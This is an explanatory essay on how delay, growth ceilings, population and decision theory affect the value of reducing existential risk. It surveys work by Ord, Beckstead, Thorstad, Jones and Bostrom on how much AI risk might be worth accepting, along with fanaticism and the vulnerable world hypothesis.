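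If value rises quickly to a plateau and stays there for a billion years, a one-year delay reduces the total by one part in a billion. If value instead grows by 2% a year until the end, the same delay lowers the value of every later year by about 2%. The total is therefore also about 2% lower, whether the end comes after a thousand years or a million. With this kind of growth, half of the total value comes in the last 35 years.

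Now suppose that waiting a year would also make humanity safer. Call the present probability of catastrophe $R$, the fraction of the future's value that the delay costs $L$, and the relative cut in risk $f$. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the delay is worthwhile when

$$f > \frac{1-R}{R}\times\frac{L}{1-L}$$

The table gives the smallest relative cut in risk that would justify waiting a year.

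| Risk of catastrophe | Value stays level for a billion years | Value grows 2% a year until the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 part in a billion | 2% (from 50% to 49%) |
| 20% | 4 parts in a billion | 8% (from 20% to 18.4%) |
| 10% | 9 parts in a billion | 18% (from 10% to 8.2%) |
| 1% | 1 part in 10 million | No cut is large enough |

With a plateau, almost any improvement in safety justifies a year's delay. With steady growth, only a substantial improvement does, and even eliminating a risk below about 2% wouldn't justify the delay.

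Steady growth until the end is hard to believe in if the end is far away, as Karnofsky's sum about the atoms in the galaxy suggests. Growth would more probably give way to a plateau, and even a short plateau changes the answer. A long period of 2% growth up to a ceiling is worth about as much as 50 years at the ceiling. If the plateau lasts $P$ years, the fraction that a year's delay costs is therefore about

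$$\frac{1}{P+50}$$

This is 2% with no plateau, 1% with a 50-year plateau, and 0.1% with a 950-year plateau. If the plateau lasts a billion years, the growth before it hardly matters.

Endless growth alone doesn't make the loss from delay large either. Ord suggests that value might grow with the cube of time as a civilisation spreads through space. If the expansion lasted $\tau$ years, a one-year delay would then lose $4/\tau$ of the total value, which is four times the share lost on a plateau but only four parts in a billion for an expansion of a billion years. Delay would lose a fixed percentage of the total only if growth were exponential.

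A civilisation that starts a year late loses an equally small share of territory, about three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies.

### If the end date moves

Human extinction might come at a certain stage of progress rather than on a certain date. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, an essay by Ord, gives the example of a technology that is more accessible and more destructive than nuclear weapons and inevitably leads to extinction soon after its discovery. Delaying all progress by a year would delay this discovery by a year too.

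In that case humanity loses nothing by delaying. It still gets every year it would have had, plus one extra year at about the present level. The delay is worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the risk, with either the plateau or 2% growth. Ord thinks our ignorance about how humanity will end undermines the usual case for advancing progress. He suggests either learning more about the connection between progress and extinction, or trying to advance some kinds of progress ahead of others.

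Delay could also make extinction more likely. Beckstead cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres wide has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth in any century, or about one in 100 million each year. If such an impact would end humanity and people couldn't yet deflect the asteroid, a year's exposure would cause an expected loss of about ten years from a billion-year plateau, compared with the one year lost to the delay itself.

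Beckstead gives a similar calculation for nuclear war. Suppose the next 100 years of progress carry a one-in-a-million chance of extinction in a nuclear war, and getting through them in 99 years would cut that chance by 1%. Speeding up by a year would then have a one-in-100-million chance of preventing extinction. If humanity's expected future is 10 billion years long, the expected gain is 100 years. He calls the numbers speculative and accepts that someone using different ones might find a loss of 100 years instead. In the plateau case, then, a delay matters mainly because it could raise or lower the risk, and the lost time itself matters very little by comparison.

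### Height and duration

Ord compares several ways to change the future besides delay and extinction, and a ceiling affects them differently. In the table, $\bar v$ is the average value per year and the end date is fixed.

| Change | Value added | On a very long plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement: everything happens $d$ years earlier | $(v_\tau-v_0)d$ | Worth $d$ years at the ceiling |
| Speed-up: progress is faster by a factor $c$ from now on | $(v_\tau-\bar v)(1-1/c)\tau$ | Worth little, because the average is close to the final level |
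| Gain: value is higher by $h$ every year | $h\tau$ | Worth more the longer the plateau lasts |
| Enhancement: value is higher by a factor $c$ every year | $(c-1)\bar v\tau$ | Worth more the higher and longer the plateau |
| Lower risk: survival is more likely by a factor $c$ | $(c-1)\bar v\tau$ | The same as an enhancement |

An improvement that somebody else would have made later counts only as an advancement. Ord thinks this applies to many inventions that seem to have improved the world permanently. People invented farming independently in at least five places, so the first farmers probably only brought it about sooner. Preventing extinction doesn't have this problem, since nobody could reverse an extinction later.

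Beckstead agrees that preventing extinction matters more than speeding up progress, but he thinks Bostrom's advice to focus on existential risk is too narrow. A permanent change in values or social norms might make the whole future 0.1% better without preventing any catastrophe, and it might be easier to achieve. He recommends aiming for good "trajectory changes", which include preventing extinction.

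### A low ceiling

If the ceiling is so low that the best possible future is hardly better than the present, $v_\tau - v_0$ is close to zero, and people lose very little by reaching that future late.

Extinction is different, because a long future can be valuable even if no year in it is better than this one. Beckstead assumed at least a 1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance that it spreads to other stars and lasts 100 trillion. Multiplying the two probabilities by 100 trillion years gives an expected future of 10 billion years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then add 10,000 years on average, whereas he thought people could realistically advance progress by decades at best.

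If technology never lets anyone leave the solar system, most of those years are lost. A 1% chance of a billion years on Earth is worth 10 million years on average, a thousand times less than if people could leave, but still 100,000 centuries. In his 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom estimated that a population of one billion people staying on Earth for a billion years would include $10^{16}$ future lives, more than a million for every person alive today.

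A low ceiling reduces the loss to roughly the value of present and near-future people only if the future is also short or the population shrinks. Even then, extinction would be one of the worst things that could happen by ordinary ethical standards. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 83 million of the people alive now. Charities can save a life from malaria for about $5,000, so at that price the reduction would be worth about $415 billion, without counting anyone born later.

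### Fewer people than the stars could hold

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that estimates like Bostrom's are far too high. He objects to how people add up risk over many centuries, and says the estimates also ignore other dangers and how populations really change.

Preventing one catastrophe doesn't guarantee a billion-year future, because another might happen the next century. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries. Bostrom's estimate of $10^{16}$ lives on Earth then falls to 4 billion, or to 100 billion if the risk is 1% a century.

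A high ceiling doesn't fully answer this objection. Thorstad applies the same correction to an estimate of $10^{36}$ lives in the Milky Way and still gets $4\times10^{25}$ at a risk of 20% a century, but he generously assumes that the whole population exists from the start. Settling the galaxy would take at least tens of thousands of years. At that level of risk, the chance of surviving for 100,000 years is about 1 in $10^{97}$, so the height of the ceiling would hardly matter. The usual reply is that risk will become very low once humanity gets through the present period, but that claim has to be defended separately.

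High background risk also makes delay more harmful. If the risk accumulates with time, a 20% risk per century removes about 0.2% of the expected future each year. That is a tenth of the 2% in the growth case, but about two million times larger than one part in a billion. Someone who accepts Thorstad's numbers therefore has less reason to wait for small improvements in safety.

His objection about population is that people may never fill the space available. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries, and he cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. The sum behind this is simple. At today's rate, about 4 billion people are born every 30 years. If each generation is 20% smaller than the one before, the total is

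$$4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + \dots = 20\ \text{billion}$$

However long humanity lasts, the number of future people never passes that limit.

Thorstad is right that the number of people a region could support is a poor forecast of how many will live there. But Geruso and Spears's total is also fragile, because it depends on birth rates staying below replacement for many centuries. If they ever returned to replacement, the sum would have no limit except the length of the future. Von Foerster's doomsday curve failed because people changed how many children they had, and they could do so again. Thorstad doubts that new fertility technology or religious groups with many children will reverse the decline, because earlier technologies such as washing machines and disposable nappies didn't, and large families have become less common even in the groups that have the most children.

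He also points out that software minds might not follow human birth rates. If somebody programmed them to value expansion, they could be far more likely than people to fill the available space. Bostrom's larger estimate, which is based on simulated minds, might therefore be less vulnerable to this objection than his smaller one.

Slower settlement matters even if people do spread through space. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether effects on the distant future are too hard to predict to guide decisions. One of his models compares spending a million dollars on global health with spending it on preventing extinction in the next thousand years, after which people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. According to Thorstad, preventing extinction is better if the later risk is below about 1.3% a century. He then supposes that each colony grows for a thousand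 years before sending ships five light years further, which lowers that threshold to about 0.15% a century.

### People who will never exist

Many people don't think a person loses anything by never coming into existence. On a "person-affecting" view, ethics is mainly about people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom considered what this view implies if nobody alive today will live to enjoy the settlement of space. Extinction is then bad because it cuts short the lives of existing people, by an average of perhaps 40 years each. He compared this with poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that preventing extinction would be very important but wouldn't outweigh everything else.

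A high ceiling matters on a person-affecting view because of medicine. If technology could stop ageing soon enough, some people now alive might live for an extremely long time. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the probability of this below 1%. Delay would then matter a lot, because people who died in the meantime would miss their chance. About 60 million people die every year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. If everyone now alive had an equal chance of surviving, a year's delay would therefore reduce what they could gain by about 0.7%. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk to about 19.4% or less. This is why Bostrom told people with a person-affecting view to balance speed against safety, though he had told other utilitarians always to choose safety.

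Beckstead rejects strict versions of the view. A common argument for them is that nobody is worse off if a happy child is never born, since that child never exists. But the same reasoning implies that nobody is better off if a child who would only suffer is never born, and almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to create that child. He also considers moderate views, which give possible people some weight but less than existing people. With a weight of 1%, the $10^{16}$ possible lives on Earth still count as much as $10^{14}$ existing ones, about 12,000 times the present population.

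This reply works only if the future is large. If 20 to 30 billion people are still to come, as projected, and each counts for 1% as much as a person alive now, together they count for as much as 200 to 300 million living people, far fewer than are alive now. So a moderate person-affecting view and Thorstad's population figures could together defeat Bostrom's conclusion, even if neither would alone.

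*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, argues that the far future's importance follows from a much broader set of moral views than Bostrom's utilitarianism. Beckstead's case doesn't require full utilitarianism either, though it does assume that good lives in later periods make the world better.

### More resources and more value

A galaxy full of people might not be a billion times as good as a planet full of them. Many people would see little benefit in doubling the Earth's population, even if everyone lived just as well and the environment didn't suffer. They might also think that after enough good centuries, each further one adds less value.

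Beckstead uses a thought experiment to test the idea that additional good lives add less value the more there have already been. World leaders decide to build an asteroid defence system, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that a vast number of people lived wonderful lives long ago in a distant part of the universe. The idea implies that this discovery should make the defence system less important, which Beckstead finds unreasonable. He adds that even a strict upper limit on the value of future periods might not matter. Such a limit would greatly reduce the loss from an existential catastrophe if humanity came close to the limit within 100 million years, but hardly at all if that took hundreds of trillions of years.

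The objection is stronger for wealth than for numbers of people. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money, but suggested that future technology might offer better uses for resources, such as longer lives and greater mental powers, whose benefits might not diminish in the same way. Nobody can check this yet, but Ord's framework doesn't depend on it. The future could be enormously valuable because of its length, even if no year were much better than the present.

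Doubts about how much wealth adds to wellbeing weaken the case against delay. Suppose that a fixed population's income grows by 2% a year for 10,000 years, and that every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. Wellbeing then rises linearly, so a year's delay loses about 0.02% of the period's total wellbeing. If wellbeing rose in proportion to income, the same delay would lose about 2%.

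## How much risk an unlimited gain would justify

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; journal version 2024) uses standard tools from economics to test whether unlimited gains from a singularity would justify almost any risk. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people who are already rich.

### Forty years of 10% growth

Jones first imagines an AI that people can run for as long as they like. While it runs, consumption grows by 10% a year, but each year it has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Once they switch it off, growth stops.

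To choose when to stop, people have to compare consumption with survival. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. If $v$ is this ratio, another year of AI adds 10% to consumption, but its 1% risk is as bad as losing $v$% of consumption. Running the AI is therefore worthwhile until $v$ reaches 10.

As people get richer, $v$ rises, because they have less use for more money and more reason to stay alive. Jones models this with a standard utility function, which gives the wellbeing from consuming $c$ in a year:

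$$u(c) = \bar u + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $c = 1$ is average American consumption today, and being dead counts as zero. The constant $\bar u$ sets how good it is to be alive. The number $\gamma$, called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if $\gamma = 1$, a quarter if $\gamma = 2$, and an eighth if $\gamma = 3$. (At $\gamma = 1$ the fraction becomes $\ln c$, and economists call this log utility.)

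If $\gamma$ is greater than 1, the fraction is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption rises, so utility can never exceed $\bar u$. With $\gamma = 2$ and today's $v$ of 6, the function is $7 - 1/c$. A year of life is then worth 6 at today's consumption, 6.9 at ten times as much, and 7 at infinite consumption, which is only a sixth more than today. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, utility has no maximum.

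| $\gamma$ | Best time to run the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

The one-in-three gamble in the first row is sensitive to the annual risk. If that risk were 2% instead of 1%, people should stop when $v$ reaches 5. Since $v$ is already 6, they should never switch the AI on, even with log utility.

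### An immediate singularity

Jones's second model offers a single choice. People can adopt a technology that kills everyone with probability $\delta$ and otherwise brings a singularity, which in this model means infinite consumption straight away. Or they can refuse it and let consumption grow by 2% a year forever. If the technology doesn't change how long people live, they should adopt it only when $\delta$ is below

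$$\delta^* = \frac{1}{1+(\gamma-1)v}\times\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{(\gamma-1)g}{\rho-b+m}}$$

The growth rate without the technology is $g$, the birth rate is $b$ and the death rate is $m$. The discount rate $\rho$ is how much less each year's wellbeing counts than the previous year's. Population growth, $b-m$, partly offsets the discounting because it adds people to enjoy the later years, so the effective discount rate is $\rho-b+m$, which Jones sets at 2%.

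With $\gamma = 2$ and $v = 6$, the first fraction is $1/7$. This is the cutoff if consumption would otherwise never grow, since utility would rise from 6 to 7 and a one-in-seven risk would cancel the gain. The second fraction is $1/2$, because ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same gain without the risk. The cutoff is therefore

$$\frac{1}{7}\times\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{14} \approx 7.1\%$$

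With $\gamma = 3$, the cutoff is $\frac{1}{13}\times\frac{1}{3}$, or about 2.6%. If the technology brought 10% annual growth instead of a singularity, the cutoffs would be 4.9% and 1.9%.

In an interview for SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones said that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity". That's a slight exaggeration, since with $\gamma = 2$, 10% growth provides two-thirds of the welfare gain that infinite consumption would.

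If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 100%. People should then accept any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

### The height of the ceiling

Physics seems to rule out infinite consumption, so a large but finite gain is more realistic. The next table gives the cutoffs if consumption jumps immediately to a ceiling, with Jones's other numbers unchanged. Without the technology, consumption still grows by 2% a year until it reaches the same ceiling.

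| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's consumption | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 1 million | 65% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| $10^{32}$ | 91% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| No ceiling | 100% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

For anyone with $\gamma$ of 2 or more, whether growth has a limit makes almost no difference to how much risk to accept. A ceiling at ten times today's consumption already justifies most of the risk that unlimited growth would. With log utility, a higher ceiling always justifies more risk, but even an enormous finite ceiling doesn't justify near-certain extinction.

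### Living for 200 years

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than extra consumption does. Jones supposes that the technology also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The cutoffs for a singularity then rise to 30.4% with $\gamma = 2$ and 26.9% with $\gamma = 3$. For 10% growth, they are 29.0% and 26.5%.

Most of this increase comes from lower mortality rather than greater wealth. At an effective discount rate of 2%, the whole future is worth as much as 50 undiscounted years. Halving the death rate lowers the effective rate to 1.5%, which raises that value to 67 years. A 25% chance of losing those 67 years would exactly cancel the gain. Any benefit from higher consumption is additional.

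Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the cutoffs. Jones lowers $\rho - b$ from 1% to −0.45%. If the death rate stays the same, the cutoffs for a singularity fall to 3.1% and 0.9%, because people are risking a more valuable future for the same limited improvement. These cutoffs approach zero as the effective discount rate approaches zero. But if the technology also halves the death rate, the future counts for 2,000 years instead of the roughly 180 it would count for without the technology. The cutoffs then rise above 90%, even with $\gamma = 3$.

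The model keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones shows that a planner could accept a large risk even without this faster growth. If the same number of people are born every year and each lives twice as long, a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%.

### A safer singularity later

Jones compares having the singularity now with never having it. He acknowledges that people might do better to wait until the technology is safer, but his comparison leaves that option out, so a risk well below his cutoff can still not be worth taking yet. When $\gamma = 2$, the cutoff is 7.1%, so a 5% risk is acceptable by his test. But on the same assumptions, waiting a year would be better if it lowered the risk below about 4.8%, and waiting ten years would be better if it lowered the risk below about 3.2%.

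Tom Houlden's extension of the model, also titled *The AI Dilemma*, allows for growth without AI and for pauses. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15 if the economy grows by 2% a year while the AI is off. Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases the pause does more harm than good, because it delays rapid growth for a small gain in safety. He later found an error in his calculation of the best length of pause, and with the correction, pausing is worthwhile in some further cases.

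Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the choice were now or never, launching would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below

$$1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

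If medicine added only 20 years instead, the limit would be 33%.

The calculation changes once waiting is possible, because people who wait can still get the gain. Suppose success is worth $V$, and $V$ is so large that life before the launch hardly counts. Launching now is worth $(1-\delta_0)V$, where $\delta_0$ is the current risk of catastrophe. Launching in a year is worth $(1-\delta_1)V$ multiplied by the chance of living that long, where $\delta_1$ is the risk at that point. $V$ cancels when the two options are compared, so its size doesn't affect the choice. People with a remaining life expectancy of 40 years have roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the risk is 20% now, waiting a year is worthwhile for them if it would lower the risk below about 18%.

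This is why Bostrom finds that an immediate launch isn't always best, even if life after it would be thousands of times better. He still favours fairly short delays, usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Including future generations would favour longer delays, as in his earlier argument about astronomical waste.

Waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* considers when to launch AGI. It finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

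### How far to trust $\gamma$

The cutoffs depend heavily on $\gamma$. With Jones's other figures, the cutoff for a singularity is 57% at $\gamma = 1.1$, 17% at 1.5, and 0.8% at 5. Economists estimate $\gamma$ from decisions about things like saving and work, which usually change people's consumption by a modest proportion. Applying those estimates to a millionfold increase in consumption is a very long extrapolation.

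Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, doubt that the same number should be used for attitudes to extinction. Someone's willingness to let their income vary from year to year may reveal little about the risks they think humanity should take. They prefer a $\gamma$ of 1.5. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, they find that the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is about 0.28%. (Their text mistakenly gives 0.0028%.) This is far below Jones's cutoffs, mainly because they don't fit the function to his estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

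Jones's function also gives absurd results for poor people. With $\gamma = 2$, utility is negative whenever $c$ is below one-seventh, or about $5,700 a year, and with $\gamma = 3$ it is negative below about $11,000. Billions of people live on less than that and don't think they would be better off dead. Jones is surely right that poorer people have more to gain from higher consumption, and the function may still describe rich people reasonably well. But it can't represent everyone whose life is at stake, because it is a single curve fitted to the average American.

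Jones also assumes that a 10% chance of killing everyone is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way, but extinction would also rule out any recovery, as in Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars. Jones accepts that many people see a difference between the two outcomes, and that taking it into account could lower the cutoffs.

Population growth can instead raise the cutoffs. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) adds the possibility that AI changes population growth, either by raising birth rates or because AI systems themselves count morally. If AI doubled population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk would rise to 52%, compared with 30% in the original model. Faster growth gives a risk above 100%, which is meaningless, because the formula stops working once the population grows as fast as the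 planner discounts the future. At or above that growth rate, total welfare is infinite even though each person's utility is bounded.

harsimony also tries giving extra people less value as the population grows. The acceptable risk is then 36% in one version and 8% in another. The model can therefore support very different policies depending on how it counts people who don't exist yet.

### Paying to make it safer

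People can also spend money to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a disease with a death rate of roughly 0.3%. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the country's annual output per person, about $85,000.

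How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In the main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This gives no weight to future generations. If they counted as much as one extra population the size of today's, the best policy would be to spend 29.5% of output each year.

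Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. The case for spending something is fairly strong, but the percentages depend on guesses about how well it works.

Someone who would accept a large risk of extinction for rapid growth can still have a strong reason to pay for safety. With log utility, growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction for rapid growth. The same planner would give up about 87% of all later consumption to remove a 10% risk.

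### When the prize is infinite

Total welfare can be infinite without a finite-time singularity. With $\gamma = 0.7$, utility eventually grows 30% as fast as consumption. If consumption grows by 30% a year, utility grows by about 9% a year. This exceeds a 3% discount rate, so discounted utility summed over all future years is infinite, even though consumption is finite on every date. Growiec and Prettner find that any risk below 100% is then acceptable.

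They also try a discount rate of 0.2%, at which even ordinary growth of 1.75% a year gives an infinite total. Refusing the technology and adopting it are then both worth infinity, so the model can't rank them.

Both problems are general. If an option has a probability $p$ of an infinite gain and its losses are finite, its expected value is

$$p\times\infty = \infty$$

The expected value is infinite whether $p$ is 99% or one in a trillion. An option with any chance of an infinite gain therefore beats every option that can only lead to finite outcomes. But if two options both have some chance of an infinite gain, expected value can't distinguish between them. Launching today with a 99% risk of extinction has the same expected value as waiting a year and launching with a 1% risk. So does never launching, if there is even a tiny chance that someone else will launch later. The possibility of an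 infinite gain therefore doesn't justify taking a greater risk when the alternative also has some chance of that gain.

A natural fix is to choose whichever option is most likely to produce the infinite gain. This rule sensibly favors waiting for the safer launch, but it also implies that raising the probability of the gain by one in a trillion would be worth any finite sacrifice, including billions of lives.

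A finite ceiling isn't enough to avoid these difficulties if nobody knows how high it is. Suppose value is proportional to the height of the ceiling, and there is a 1/2 chance that the ceiling is 2, a 1/4 chance that it is 4, a 1/8 chance that it is 8, and so on. Every possible ceiling is finite, but the expected value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times2+\tfrac{1}{4}\times4+\tfrac{1}{8}\times8+\dots = 1+1+1+\dots = \infty$$

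Current physics gives finite limits, but it could be wrong. The expected value stays finite only if the probability of ever-higher limits falls faster than their value rises.

Infinity can also make every choice look pointless. If the universe is infinite, it may already contain infinitely many good and bad lives. Bostrom points out in *Infinite Ethics* that adding or removing a finite amount of value would then leave the total unchanged, so a theory that judges actions by the total would rank saving a planet no higher than destroying it. He concludes that attempts to repair such theories work only partly and have serious side effects. One is "fanaticism", in which a tiny chance of an infinite gain outweighs everything finite.

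Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, are more optimistic about ordinary decisions. They argue that if people can affect only a finite part of an infinite universe, many theories allow them to ignore the rest and compare the finite differences. That approach would handle nearly every choice if the physical limits on growth are real. It doesn't help in the unlikely case that actions now could have predictable infinite effects, which they regard as an unsolved problem.

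### For and against fanaticism

Philosophers also use "fanaticism" for a similar view about finite values. On this view, for any good outcome and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that having that probability of winning it is better than having the good outcome for certain. This view can matter in practice even if the possible gain is limited, as long as the limit is high. A one in $10^{20}$ chance of creating Bostrom's $10^{38}$ simulated lives has an expected value of $10^{18}$ lives, over 100 million times the number of people alive today.

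Most people find this hard to accept, but Hayden Wilkinson defended it in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), and the best argument for it starts from trades that each seem reasonable. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for another year of happy life. They can repeatedly swap the ticket for one with a 0.1% lower chance of working and a prize ten times as long. After 50,000 swaps, they have exchanged a year of life for a chance of about 2 in $10^{22}$ of living for $10^{50{,}000}$ years, and will almost certainly die immediately.

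Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, and recommends giving up a certain good, however great, for a minute chance of something enormous.
- It is timid, and sometimes permits turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It is non-transitive, so that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

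Someone who refuses to end up with the nearly worthless ticket has to either reject one of the swaps or deny that a series of improvements must be an improvement overall. Denying this makes it hard to rank options at all. For most people, the practical choice is between recklessness and timidity.

One timid approach is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But then a tiny change in probability that crosses the threshold can matter more than any change in the size of the prize. The results also depend on how people divide up the possibilities, since a serious danger can consist of many separate possibilities that each fall below the threshold.

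### A limit on value

A tidier form of timidity holds that no outcome can be worth more than some maximum. A small enough chance of any outcome is then worth very little, and nothing has infinite expected value. Leonard Savage's axioms, one of the standard foundations of decision theory, imply that utility is bounded. A defender of bounded value can therefore say that the limit follows from plausible principles of rational choice and isn't just a way of avoiding awkward conclusions.

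Jones's model doesn't provide this protection, because it limits only each person's utility in a single year. The total can still become infinite if there are endless years or people, as it does when the population growth rate reaches the discount rate. To rule this out, the limit has to apply to the value of the whole future.

A limit on the value of one person's consumption seems reasonable. Someone already 1,000 times richer than the average American, with a $\gamma$ of 2, would refuse infinite wealth if it carried more than about a 1 in 7,000 risk of death. Most people wouldn't think this too cautious. A limit on the value of the whole future is harder to accept. Under such a limit, a civilisation that has already achieved all but a millionth of the greatest possible value should refuse any gamble with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, even if success would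 give wonderful lives to a trillion times as many people. If there is also a limit on how bad things can get, further suffering hardly counts in a world that is already bad enough.

Such a limit also faces the objection, which Beckstead raised with his asteroid defence system, that it makes decisions depend on facts that seem irrelevant. In Wilkinson's version, whether to gamble on a new technology could depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. People could avoid this by counting only the value that their choices can affect, but then two groups whose choices affect different things could disagree about which future would be better, even if they agreed on all the facts and values.

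## Whether danger ends when technology stops advancing

In Jones's second model, people face the danger only once, at launch. In the real world, one dangerous invention may follow another, and the chance of a long future depends on their combined risk. A ceiling on technology would mean there is a last invention, which could end some dangers and make others permanent.

### Surviving every century

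If $r_1$ is the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, $r_2$ the chance in the next, and so on, the chance of never having one is

$$S = (1-r_1)(1-r_2)(1-r_3)\cdots$$

In *The precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If the risk stayed at one in six each century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be $(5/6)^{10}$, or about 16%, and the chance of surviving fifty would be about 1 in 9,000. Any constant risk brings the chance of survival toward zero over time, though a smaller risk takes longer.

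Suppose instead that the risk starts at one in six and halves every century. The chance of surviving forever is then

$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times\tfrac{11}{12}\times\tfrac{23}{24}\times\tfrac{47}{48}\times\cdots \approx 70\%$$

Nearly all the danger comes early. The chance of surviving the first three centuries is 73%, and all later centuries together lower it by only three percentage points.

The risk has to fall fast enough, though. If it goes from one in six to one in seven, then one in eight, and so on, the chance of surviving $n$ centuries is

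$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times\tfrac{6}{7}\times\tfrac{7}{8}\times\cdots = \frac{5}{n+5}$$

If the risk of catastrophe is a sixth in the first century, a seventh in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on, the chance of survival, $S$, is a third after ten centuries and 5% after a hundred, and it eventually approaches zero. $S$ stays above zero only if the risks add up to a finite total, and these grow without limit when added together. If the risk instead halved each century, from a sixth to a twelfth to a twenty-fourth and so on, the total would be a third.

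### Black balls

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

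Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone forbids, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. By "devastation" he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. That is well short of an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention ever threatened human survival.

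If the number of possible inventions is finite, the danger from making new ones must eventually end. But people who go on to make every possible invention will make all the dangerous ones too. Suppose there are ten dangerous inventions, and each has a one-in-six chance of ending civilisation soon after its discovery. The chance of surviving all ten is only about 16%. As with the capability threshold, a limit on technology protects people only if it prevents them from reaching the dangerous inventions.

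If discovery never ends, danger may recur forever. The chance of surviving would then fall toward zero if new inventions stayed equally dangerous on average. But humanity could survive indefinitely if dangerous inventions became rare quickly enough to keep the total risk finite, for example if the risk halved every century. The physical limit on the number of ways to arrange matter suggests that the number of possible inventions is finite, though it could still be far more than anyone will have time to make.

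### Dangers of passing through and dangers of staying

Bostrom illustrates a black ball with an alternative history of nuclear weapons. Suppose that in the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments might have closed physics departments, confiscated glass and batteries, and shot people for owning them. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic one, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns once survivors relearn how to make glass and electricity.

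A dangerous discovery happens once, but the danger lasts as long as people have the materials and knowledge to use it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished transition risks from state risks. A transition risk comes from passing through a change, such as switching on the first superintelligent machine, and disappears once the change is over. A state risk comes from remaining in a situation, such as a world with large nuclear arsenals, and accumulates as long as the situation lasts.

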